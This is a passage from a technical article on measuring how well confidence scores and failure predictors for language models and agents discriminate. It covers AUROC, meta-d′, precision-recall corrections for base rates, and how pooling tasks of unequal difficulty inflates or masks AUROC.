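| 1 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

All four observers use their evidence perfectly, but AUROC rises as the task gets easier. Progress could lower AUROC in the Model A example, but this case differs because the same evidence determines both the answer and the confidence. On an easy task, errors occur mostly when the evidence falls just across the midpoint, so they tend to come with low confidence. An external predictor with frozen scores has no such link to the evaluated model's answers.

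The proposed remedy is meta-d′, the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Researchers fit it to the ratings and divide it by the actual d′ to get the M-ratio. If a person's d′ is 3 but their confidence has an AUROC of 0.80, their meta-d′ is roughly 2 and their M-ratio is about 0.67. This means that about a third of the evidence behind their answers was lost when they rated their confidence. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a ratio above 1 indicates that confidence drew on information that didn't drive the answer.

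Tests on people largely support the correction. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures, using three sets of experiments with easier and harder stimuli to test how much each one depends on task performance. Type-2 AUROC was higher on the easiest items than on the hardest by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, a very large effect. The M-ratio was 0.18 standard deviations lower on the easiest items, so it slightly overcorrects. A person's M-ratio from 400 trials on one day also agreed poorly with the same person's M-ratio on another day (a reliability of 0.42, where 1 is perfect).

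Language models show a similar link between performance and AUROC. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues asked models to predict yes-or-no outcomes from 31 tables of data on subjects such as finance and medicine (*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, 2025). The better a model separated the two outcomes in a dataset, the better its confidence separated its own right and wrong predictions.

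Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied meta-d′ to three models on three two-choice tasks. The models had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, on 10,000 or 20,000 sentences per task. These are some of the results:

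| Model and task | d′ | Type-2 AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.874 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.772 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.726 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.805 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.668 | 0.77 |

GPT-5's AUROC varies considerably between tasks, but its M-ratios don't differ significantly. Across all nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. In the last two rows, DeepSeek has the higher AUROC and Mistral has the higher M-ratio, but those rows differ in both model and task. When Servajean and Servajean compared different models on the same task, the two measures mostly led to the same conclusions.

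Task difficulty may not explain all of the variation in AUROC. The models used the full confidence scale only when judging whether sentences were positive or negative, and every model also had its highest d′ on that task. On the other tasks, more ratings were tied, and ties pull AUROC towards 0.5.

Meta-d′ also works only for tasks with two possible answers. An open-ended question, such as who wrote a certain novel, doesn't give the model two categories to tell apart, so d′ has no clear meaning. Some researchers have used "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that d′ and meta-d′ are then derived from the same table of correctness and confidence, which forces their ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of that paper made this mistake.

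The current version replaces the M-ratio with the information that confidence provides about correctness, divided by the total uncertainty about correctness. On 5,000 trivia questions, this measure and AUROC ranked four small open models in the same order. The least accurate model, the base version of Llama 3 8B, had the highest AUROC (0.847), and the most accurate, Gemma 2 9B, had the lowest (0.760). An earlier version reported that accuracy and informative confidence were perfectly inversely related. That result disappeared after Cacioli corrected an automatic grader that had rejected many right answers because they were wordy.

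The new measure still depends on the success rate, even though it divides by total uncertainty. For a calibrated predictor, it equals the log-loss skill score, which is 0.30 for A's predictor and 0.12 for B's. If the success rate rises from 0.60 to 0.95 while A's predictor keeps the same score distributions for successes and failures, the measure falls from 0.30 to 0.21, but AUROC stays at 0.81.

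## Precision and recall depend on the success rate and on which outcome is counted

Precision and recall describe how well a predictor picks out one kind of item. Suppose a user wants to find the evaluated model's failures and flags every answer whose predicted probability of success is below a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are failures. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of all failures that the user flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of successes that the user flags by mistake. If TP is the number of flagged failures, FP the number of flagged successes and FN the number of failures left unflagged, then

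precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

In the running example, flagging Model A's 50 low-scored items catches 35 of its 40 failures, along with 15 successes, so precision is 0.70 and recall is 0.875. Flagging Model B's 50 low-scored items catches 7 of its 10 failures, along with 43 successes, so precision is 0.14 and recall is 0.70.

Most of the difference in precision comes from the failure rates. Let π be the share of items that belong to the class the user is looking for, which here is the failure rate. Then

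precision = π × hit rate / (π × hit rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are each calculated within a single class, and AUROC depends only on these two rates. Precision also depends on the sizes of the classes. The table shows 1,000 answers and a predictor with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

| Failure rate | Flagged failures | Flagged successes | Precision |
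|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 50 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 12 | 98 | 0.11 |

The share of failures that the predictor flags is the same in every row, and so is the share of successes it flags. Precision falls because there are fewer failures to flag correctly and more successes to flag by mistake.

The same effect appears when the user looks for successes. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a linear classifier on the final hidden state of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to decide which answers need no human review. On data like the classifier's training data, almost all of it reading comprehension, Gemma's success rate was 0.81, and the classifier had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.76. On six other datasets, the success rate was 0.65, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.63.

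The lower success rate alone can account for almost all of the fall in precision. On the original data, the classifier accepted 76.1% of the right answers and 17.9% of the wrong ones. With those two rates unchanged and a success rate of 0.65, the formula gives a precision of 0.89, almost exactly what the researchers found. The success rate doesn't explain the fall in recall, because recall is calculated only from the successes. Recall fell because the classifier gave lower scores to right answers on the new datasets.

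At the same threshold on the original data, the classifier's precision is 0.95 for successes but only about 0.45 for failures. A reader who sees one of these figures without knowing which outcome it refers to could easily misjudge the classifier.

The choice of class also affects F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Accepting every answer gives an F1 of 0.89 for successes, because recall is 1 and precision is 0.81. The trained classifier has an F1 of 0.84, although its AUROC of 0.88 is the highest of the eight methods compared. The model's stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.57, but its F1 is 0.90 because nearly every answer passes this threshold.

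### Average precision

Average precision removes the need to choose a threshold. Rank the items from most to least likely to belong to the class being sought, and lower the threshold step by step. If R_k and P_k are the recall and precision at step k, then

AP = Σ (R_k − R_{k−1}) P_k.

Average precision is the mean, over all the sought items, of the precision when each one enters the flagged group, with tied items entering together. Flagging Model A's low-scored group first catches 87.5% of its failures at a precision of 0.70. The remaining 12.5% are caught only when the user flags everything, at a precision of 0.40. Average precision for Model A's failures is therefore 0.875 × 0.70 + 0.125 × 0.40, or about 0.66.

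A predictor with random scores flags the same share of failures as of successes at any threshold. Its hit rate equals its false-alarm rate, the two cancel in the formula, and precision is π throughout. So its average precision is π as well, which gives each class its own baseline:

| Class sought | A's average precision | A's baseline | B's average precision | B's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
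| Failures | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Successes | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A's predictor looks far better than B's at finding failures but worse at finding successes. The scores and outcomes are the same in both rows, so a researcher could reverse the ranking just by changing which outcome counts as positive.

In small test sets, the baseline for random rankings is slightly higher than π, because a failure ranked near the top by chance adds a lot to the average. With ten failures among 200 items and no ties, random rankings have a mean average precision of 0.07, compared with 0.05 for a constant prediction.

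Even the worst possible ranking scores above zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, point out that the number of false alarms can't exceed the number of items outside the sought class. At recall r, precision is therefore at least πr/(1 − π + πr). The area under this minimum curve is

1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π,

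which is 0.005 when the sought class makes up 1% of the items and 0.31 when it makes up half. A researcher who discards most of the common class to balance a test set thus raises the minimum by about 0.3 without changing the predictor. For Model B's successes the minimum is 0.84, so a predictor that ranked every one of B's failures above every success would still appear to do well.

Boyd and colleagues propose subtracting the minimum area from the measured area and dividing by the difference between the maximum and the minimum, which puts the worst ranking at 0 and the best at 1. They recommend this especially before averaging over several tasks, because the minimum for one balanced task can exceed the combined areas of all the others. But random rankings would still get different normalised scores, about 0.35 for Model A's successes and 0.68 for Model B's.

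### Correcting precision for the base rate

The simplest correction is lift, which is precision divided by π. Flagging the low-scored group gives a lift of 1.75 for A and 2.8 for B, so B now scores higher. This comparison isn't fair either, because lift can't exceed 1/π, which is 2.5 for A and 20 for B. If Model A failed on 5% of items and its predictor kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, the lift would rise from 1.75 to 3.1.

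Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object more generally to taking ordinary averages of precision. A precision of 0.5 means one false alarm for every failure found, and a precision of 0.1 means nine. The mean of these precisions is 0.3, which implies 2.3 false alarms per failure, although the mean number is five. They therefore rescale the reciprocal of precision so that flagging everything scores 0 and perfect precision scores 1:

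precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision).

Substituting the earlier formula for precision reduces precision gain to 1 − (false-alarm rate / hit rate), which does not depend on π. The precision gain is 1 − 0.25/0.875 = 0.71 for A and 1 − 0.226/0.70 = 0.68 for B. The predictors therefore have nearly equal precision gain at this threshold, although their precisions are 0.70 and 0.14.

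Recall gain applies the same rescaling to recall, and it does depend on π. It is 0.90 for A and 0.98 for B, although A's predictor has the higher recall. This happens because recall gain is zero when recall equals π, and π is very low when there are few failures. The area under the curve of precision gain against recall gain therefore also depends on π. It is 0.68 for A's predictor, but it would be 0.71 if failures made up 5% of the items and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

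Another approach is to recalculate precision at an agreed reference share, π₀. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) does this by multiplying false alarms by π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)). With a reference failure rate of 50%, Model B's 43 false alarms count as 2.26, and its precision becomes 7/9.26, or 0.76. Model A's 15 false alarms count as ten, and its precision becomes 35/45, or 0.78.

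| Flagging the low-scored group | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Lift | 1.75 | 2.8 |
| Precision gain | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Precision at a 50% failure rate | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Precision at a 5% failure rate | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on credit-card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. They discarded random transactions until the test set had the reference share of fraud, repeated this, and averaged the results. The average was very close to the value from the formula, which needs no resampling.

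On four datasets where the sought class made up less than 1% of items, precision-based scores with a 50% reference ranked classifiers more like AUROC than like the original scores. Siblini and colleagues therefore recommend a reference close to the real share of that class. For a success predictor, a natural choice is the failure rate that the user expects in practice, with the same rate used for every evaluated model.

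Macro precision is the average of the precision for failures and the precision for successes, so it doesn't require choosing one class. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that it still depends on class sizes. Macro precision is 0.80 for A and 0.56 for B, but 0.82 and 0.74 when the two classes are given equal total weight before each precision is calculated. F1 can be adjusted in the same way, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through their internal features, includes a version of F1 with a fixed class share.

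All these corrections, like AUROC's invariance, assume that the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, but they rarely do when the evaluated model improves. The corrections are also imprecise when there are few failures. For example, moving two of Model B's failures to its high-scored group would lower the precision gain from 0.68 to 0.55.

### Precision-recall or AUROC for rare failures

Many researchers prefer precision-recall curves to AUROC when the class they are looking for is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, illustrate why with two sets of 20 items, one with ten positives and the other with five. A classifier with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 has an accuracy of 0.6 on both sets, but its precision is 0.6 on the first and 0.33 on the second. They argue that people tend to misread a low false-alarm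 rate as meaning few false alarms.

The argument is persuasive for a strong model that fails on 2% of its answers. A reviewer using the predictor from the first table reads about eight correct answers for every failure found. If the predictor gives only two scores, its AUROC is 0.75 at any failure rate. Planning the reviewer's workload therefore requires the precision, which changes with the failure rate.

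It doesn't follow that the area under the precision-recall curve is the best measure for choosing between predictors. Saito and Rehmsmeier restrict their analysis to evaluating a finished classifier, although they also consider the area effective for comparisons. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute its general superiority for comparisons when classes are unequal. They express both areas as averages over thresholds placed at the scores of the sought items:

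AUROC = 1 − mean(false-alarm rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean(false-alarm rate / share of items flagged).

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and average precision is an estimate of it. Because precision divides by the share of items flagged, AUPRC gives extra weight to false alarms at the top of the ranking, where few items have been flagged.

Average precision can give far more weight to ranking mistakes near the top of the list than to those further down. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,000 answers, and a predictor ranks the answers from most to least likely to be wrong. If the top answer is correct and the second is a failure, swapping them raises average precision by 0.025. If the last failure is in 501st place, swapping it with a correct answer in 500th place raises average precision by 0.000004. Either swap raises AUROC by 0.00005.

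Whether this weighting is desirable depends on what the predictor is used for. Two more invented predictors score the same 1,000 answers. Predictor C identifies a quarter of the failures with certainty and gives all other answers the same score. Predictor D does the same for a quarter of the successes.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Average precision, 20 failures | 0.265 | 0.026 |
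| Average precision, 500 failures | 0.625 | 0.571 |

With 20 failures, C is ideal for a reviewer who has time to check five answers, because all five will be failures. D is better for a user who must catch every failure, because that user can send out 245 answers unchecked with D and none with C. Average precision is nevertheless ten times as high for C as for D.

The example supports McDermott and colleagues' advice to choose a metric based on how the predictor will be used. They recommend AUROC when missed cases are especially harmful or the use is unknown, and precision-recall area when false alarms are the main problem and fairness between groups is not a concern. They also claim that class imbalance isn't the key factor, which needs some qualification. Average precision favours C at both failure rates, but C's lead grows from 0.05 to 0.24 when failures become rare. The choice of metric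 therefore matters more when a strong model rarely fails, but the rarity of failures doesn't determine which metric is right. If the user already knows how many answers reviewers can check, precision and recall at that number are more informative than AUROC or precision-recall area.

McDermott and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the correction that raises AUPRC most will be in the group with more positives. They simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly kept the best of 15 random adjustments to the ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved discrimination in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives, but the bias toward the group with more positives grew as the rates diverged. For a success predictor, this could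 mean neglecting subjects in which the evaluated model rarely fails. The proof assumes perfect calibration in the group with fewer positives, which real predictors seldom achieve.

The preference for AUPRC is also weakly supported in the literature. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced classes. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

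### Accuracy-rejection curves

A user who declines the lowest-scored answers first can plot the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share declined. This accuracy is the precision for successes, and the curve starts at the evaluated model's success rate. With a constant predictor the curve stays at that rate, so the area under it equals the success rate. The area is 0.81 for A's predictor and 0.98 for B's, but a constant prediction for Model B would score 0.95, more than the 0.91 of a perfect predictor for Model A. A's predictor achieves 0.68 of the possible improvement over a constant, and B's achieves 0.53. The full curve is still useful for decisions. Yona and colleagues recommend a similar plot of correct answers kept against the error rate, because a single AUROC doesn't show how many correct answers are lost to reach a particular target. With a target of 95% accuracy, Alves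 and Vermeersch's classifier could accept 62.1% of answers on the original data, where the curve starts at 0.81. On the six new datasets, the curve starts at 0.65 and the classifier could accept only 20.7%, even with a newly chosen threshold.

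## How pooling tasks of unequal difficulty changes AUROC

Benchmarks usually combine many tasks, and researchers often report one AUROC for all the items together. A predictor can get a high pooled AUROC by scoring successes above failures within each task, or just by giving higher scores to items from tasks on which the evaluated model does better.

### Within-task and cross-task pairs

In a pooled test set, the success and the failure in each AUROC pair may come from the same task or from different tasks. If task k has S_k successes and F_k failures, and the whole set has S successes and F failures, the within-task share of the pairs is

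w = Σ S_k F_k / (S × F).

Pooled AUROC is then a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to study monitors that predict whether an agent's run will fail. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) applies it to predictions of whether a chain of reasoning will reach the right answer. In both papers, a task is a single problem that a model attempts several times.

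With more than a few tasks, most pairs are cross-task. Take K tasks of n items each, with success rates p_k that average q. Task k contributes n²p_k(1 − p_k) within-task pairs, out of K²n²q(1 − q) pairs in total. The average of p_k(1 − p_k) is q(1 − q) minus the variance of the success rates, as in the derivation of Murphy's decomposition, so

w = (1/K) × [1 − Var(p) / (q(1 − q))].

The within-task share is therefore at most 1/K, and it gets smaller as the success rates diverge.

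| Equal-sized tasks | Cross-task share, equal success rates | Cross-task share, half the tasks at 0.9 and half at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 10 | 90% | 96.4% |
| 50 | 98% | 99.3% |
| 500 | 99.8% | 99.93% |

In real test sets, too, most pairs are cross-task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed one with 500 coding problems and ten attempts at each, where 99.93% of the pairs are cross-task. Pooling just a few large groups also produces mostly cross-task pairs. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tested models on four sets of questions about sounds and images, with 1,000, 1,480, 1,000 and 250 questions. Even if the success rates were equal across the four sets, about 69% of the pairs would be cross-task.

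A large cross-task share inflates AUROC only if success rates differ between tasks. If every task had the same success rate, recognising the task would not help, and a predictor could order cross-task pairs correctly only by judging the items.

The split also depends on what counts as a task. Suppose a predictor gives lower scores to harder physics questions. It is discriminating within a task if the task is physics as a whole, but between tasks if each question is a task with many sampled answers. If each question is a task with only one answer, there are no within-task pairs. Bulut points out that a pooled AUROC from such data can't show whether a predictor's scores depend on the attempt or only on the question.

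### The task-average predictor

The task-average predictor gives every item its task's success rate, so it can't distinguish between items of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the predictor with two coding problems from the Django software project. An agent attempted each problem ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once.

| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Points |
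|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy | Hard | 81 | 81 |
| Hard | Easy | 1 | 0 |
| Hard | Hard | 9 | 4.5 |

The total is 90 points from 100 pairs, for a pooled AUROC of 0.90. All the scores within each task are equal, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same counts, but with scores of 1 and 0 instead of success rates. The pooled AUROC is again 0.90, because only the order of the tasks matters.

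Fairness researchers measure the two directions of a cross-group comparison separately. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) defines the xAUC as the probability that a positive case from one group outscores a negative case from another. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on medical prediction, writes the overall AUROC for two groups as a weighted sum of two within-group AUROCs and two xAUCs. For the Django problems, the xAUC for easy successes against hard failures has a weight of 0.81, and the opposite direction has a weight of 0.01. A predictor can therefore rank almost all cross-task pairs correctly by scoring the easy task above the hard one.

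The same reasoning gives a general formula for tasks of equal size. Suppose we draw two tasks at random, with replacement, and then one item from each. The tasks have success rates p and p′, where p is the higher. The task-average predictor orders the pair correctly when the easier task's item succeeds and the harder task's item fails, which has probability p(1 − p′). It orders the pair wrongly when the opposite happens, which has probability p′(1 − p). The difference between these probabilities is p − p′.

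Averaged over all draws, the probability of a correctly ordered pair exceeds that of a wrongly ordered pair by E|p − p′|, the mean gap between two random tasks. The probability of drawing one success and one failure is 2q(1 − q). AUROC exceeds one half by half the difference between the correct and wrong shares of success-failure pairs, so

pooled AUROC = 1/2 + E|p − p′| / (4q(1 − q)).

If the tasks differ in size, the formula still holds as long as larger tasks have a proportionally higher chance of being drawn.

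| Success rates | Overall rate q | Mean gap | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 and 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The mean gap for two tasks is half the difference between their success rates, because two random draws pick the same task half the time. Small differences between tasks matter a lot when the evaluated model rarely fails. In the third row, a difference of 0.08 between the two success rates inflates AUROC as much as a difference of 0.4 does in the second row, because most of the few failures come from the harder task.

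Medical simulations provide a check on the last row. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, uniformly distributed risks gave an AUROC of 0.83. A distribution with two extreme peaks gave 0.93, and a bell-shaped one gave 0.67.

### Using the formula as a baseline

No predictor that uses only the task can have a higher pooled AUROC than the task-average predictor. For any two tasks, pairs with a success on the easier task and a failure on the harder one are more common than the reverse, so ranking the easier task higher always gives a higher AUROC. Anyone who knows the size and success rate of each task can therefore calculate how much of a pooled AUROC could come from task recognition alone.

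For two tasks of equal size with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, scoring every item by its task's success rate gives a baseline pooled AUROC of 0.71. A predictor with a pooled AUROC of 0.80 must distinguish between items within a task to some extent, unless the difference is due to chance. If the success rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the baseline rises to 0.90, so the same 0.80 falls below it. The predictor may still distinguish between items within a task, because its low score could come from ordering the tasks badly.

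The task-average baseline is unreliable when each task has only a few items. Suppose every task has four items and a true success rate of 0.5. The observed success rates will differ by chance, and a predictor that uses them will have an AUROC of about 0.77, even though the tasks are equally difficult. The AUROC is too high because each item's own outcome contributes to its prediction.

A common solution is to score each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at the same task. With many tasks, this brings the AUROC in the example back to about 0.50. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated AUROC with and without each run's own outcome in the success rate for tau2-bench, a test of agents in areas such as retail and telecom support, with about four runs for each combination of task and model. The median AUROC over 18 groups of runs was 0.954 with the run's own outcome included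 and 0.855 without it.

Bulut describes an odd side effect of leaving out the item's own outcome. In a task with nine successes in ten attempts, each successful attempt scores 8/9 and the failed attempt scores 9/9. Every failure outscores every success in its own task, so the within-task AUROC is 0. For the two Django problems, this lowers the pooled AUROC from 0.90 to 0.81. With hundreds of tasks, the effect on the pooled AUROC is negligible, but 0.5 is still the right reference for a predictor with no information within tasks.

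### Compression of real differences

Pooling can also hide improvements. Suppose a predictor scores every attempt at the easy Django problem above every attempt at the hard one. It always earns 81 of the 82 points for cross-task pairs, so

pooled AUROC = 0.81 + 0.18 × within-task AUROC.

When the within-task AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the pooled AUROC rises only from 0.90 to 0.99. A nearly useless predictor with a within-task AUROC of 0.55 has a pooled AUROC of 0.909, while a fairly good one with 0.75 has 0.945. Pooling shrinks the gap between them from 0.20 to less than 0.04, which random variation in a small test set could easily hide.

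The effect of adding more tasks depends on whether scores from different tasks are comparable. With 250 tasks at a success rate of 0.9 and 250 at 0.1, within-task pairs make up only 0.07% of all success-failure pairs. If a predictor's within-task AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1.0 while its cross-task AUROC stays the same, its pooled AUROC rises by less than 0.0004.

However, a predictor that recognises individual successes would usually improve on cross-task pairs as well. Suppose its scores have the same meaning in every task, so that every success on an easy task outscores every failure on any easy task, and likewise for the hard tasks. The pooled AUROC then rises from 0.90 to 0.99, as it did with two tasks. The tiny share of within-task pairs is therefore a poor guide to how much judging individual items can affect pooled AUROC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues conclude that cross-task comparisons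 dominate pooled AUROC. This is correct as a count of pairs, but showing that a predictor orders those pairs by difficulty alone requires separate evidence.

### Masking of good rankings

Pooling can also make AUROC too low. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that inconsistent ranking between groups can lower the overall AUROC even when the ranking within each group is good.

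As an extreme example, suppose a predictor ranks the attempts at each Django problem perfectly but scores every attempt at the hard problem above every attempt at the easy one. It ranks all 18 within-task pairs correctly, along with the pair of the hard success and the easy failure, but gets the other 81 pairs wrong. Its pooled AUROC is 0.19, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores.

A milder version could easily arise in practice. Suppose an analyst converts perfectly ranked scores to ranks from 1 to 10 within each problem, perhaps to put two predictors on a common scale. On the easy problem, the one failure has rank 1 and the successes have ranks 2 to 10. On the hard problem, the failures have ranks 1 to 9 and the success has rank 10. The 81 pairs of an easy success and a hard failure now contribute only 49 points, and the pooled AUROC is 0.68. The ranking within each problem is still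 perfect, but the conversion has removed all information about which problem is easier.

Whether the low score is misleading depends on how the predictions are used. If a user accepts the ten highest-scored attempts overall, the predictor with an AUROC of 0.19 picks all ten attempts at the hard problem, and nine of them are wrong. For this use, the low AUROC reflects the predictor's poor performance. But if the user wants to submit the best attempt at each problem, the same predictor picks a successful attempt for both. By contrast, the task-average predictor's top ten attempts include nine successes, but it can't help the user choose between attempts at the same problem.

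### Simpson's paradox and changes of rank

The predictor with a pooled AUROC of 0.19 is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Higher scores are associated with success within each problem but with failure in the pooled data, because the hard problem has both the higher scores and most of the failures.

A related reversal can occur when researchers compare two predictors:

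| Predictor | AUROC, easy problem | AUROC, hard problem | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Perfect rankings, converted to ranks within each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

One predictor is better on both problems but worse on the pooled data. Ghinassi and colleagues warn that pooling can reverse the ranking of methods in this way, and connect this reversal to Simpson's paradox. They therefore use the unweighted average of the AUROCs for their four question sets as their main result.

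The reversal comes entirely from the cross-task pairs, which don't affect the AUROC of any single task. Both predictors score the same items, so each task has the same weight for both. A predictor with a higher AUROC on every task would therefore also have a higher weighted average of the within-task AUROCs, whatever the weights. The cause is slightly different in the textbook paradox, where one treatment looks worse overall because doctors gave it to sicker patients.

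Ghinassi and colleagues still use pooled data for some comparisons of two methods on the same questions. They argue that the effect of differences between question sets is common to both methods and largely cancels out. This is true only if the methods have similar cross-task AUROCs. The difference between two pooled AUROCs is

w × (difference in within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (difference in cross-task AUROC).

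When w, the share of pairs from the same task, is small, nearly all of the difference between two methods' pooled AUROCs can come from cross-task pairs. Scoring both methods on the same questions reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove the advantage one method gets from ranking the tasks by difficulty more accurately. Some methods do swap ranks between the pooled and per-task averaged results in the same paper.

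### How predictors recognise tasks without a label

A predictor can benefit from differences in difficulty without a task label, because any feature that varies between tasks can partly substitute for the label.

The topic and wording of an item are the most obvious clues to its difficulty. The predictor that Ge and colleagues built for coding problems reached an AUROC of 0.841 on problems it hadn't seen in training, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues note, and 0.786 when it used only the problem statement. These predictions don't depend on anything that happens during a run. Keeping the test problems out of the training data prevents a predictor from memorising their success rates, but the predictor can still learn which kinds of problem are hard and apply this to new ones.

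Run length can also reveal a task's difficulty, because hard problems tend to need longer runs. Mehtiyev and Assunção, cited by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, analyzed 9,374 coding-agent runs and found that for any one agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the relationship often reversed. A predictor that associates length with failure may therefore be detecting hard problems instead of runs that are going badly.

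The design of a test can also leak run length. If a monitor reads the first quarter of each run, the amount of text it reads indicates how long the whole run will be, which would be unknown while the run was in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor and measured an AUROC of 0.630 at the quarter mark. When the monitor instead read a fixed number of turns, similar to the number in a quarter of a run, its AUROC was 0.566. Position within a run creates a similar problem if a monitor scores every step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a step from a successful run may outscore a step from a failed one just because the successful run is nearly over.

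The format of an answer also affects how certain a model appears. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues measured five models' confidence in each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. One measure was the gap between the raw scores of the model's first and twentieth choices of token. The gap averaged 14.6 for ordinary text and 23.1 for tokens containing digits, with punctuation and mathematical symbols in between. An answer full of numbers can therefore look more certain than one in prose, even if it's no more likely to be right.

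These format effects don't necessarily match difficulty. When the researchers weighted the four token types equally, so that the mix of tokens no longer affected the average, the scores identified easier questions better for all five models. The mix had apparently been obscuring differences in difficulty. But the researchers made this comparison within each benchmark, so format could still help a predictor tell a benchmark with numerical answers from one with written answers.

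Hidden activations carry many of these clues. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on agents' activations partway through a run. The classifiers identified which software project a problem came from with an AUROC of up to 1.00, and the activations explained up to 98% of the variation in the length of the run so far. A probe trained to predict success can use the same information, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

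Bulut found signs of this in a probe that read a reasoning model's activations early in its answers to maths problems. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but it was no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. Its pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by 16 tokens and was about 0.55 from 32 tokens onward. If the probe had been detecting how well the attempt was going, its AUROC should have risen as the attempt went on. Bulut concludes that the probe was picking up leftover information from the prompt, which faded as the model wrote more.

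*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* proposes a measure of how well a predictor orders tasks. The measure replaces each score with the average score for that task and recalculates the pooled AUROC. All within-task pairs become ties, so the result depends only on which tasks have higher average scores. For the two Django problems, any predictor with a higher average on the easy problem gets 0.90, however small the difference.

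A high value on this measure doesn't show that a predictor relies on clues about the task, although the paper interprets the measure as the effect of difficulty alone. A perfect predictor that judged each attempt individually would also give higher scores on average to attempts at the easy problem, because more of them succeed. It would get the same 0.90 as the task-average predictor, and you could tell the two apart only by comparing them on within-task pairs.

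## Measuring discrimination within tasks

An analyst can remove cross-task pairs by calculating AUROC separately for each task. A single summary figure then depends on how the analyst averages the per-task values.

### Averages and weights

An invented test set has three tasks of 100 items each.

| Task | Successes | Failures | Success-failure pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 5 | 475 | 0.90 |
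| Medium | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
| Hard | 10 | 90 | 900 | 0.70 |

If task k has an AUROC of A_k and a weight of w_k, the weighted mean is Σ w_k A_k / Σ w_k. With S_k successes and F_k failures in task k, the usual weights give these results:

| Weight of task k | Mean | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.73 | How well does the predictor rank the items of a random task? |
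| Number of items | 0.73 | How well does it rank the items of the task that a random item comes from? |
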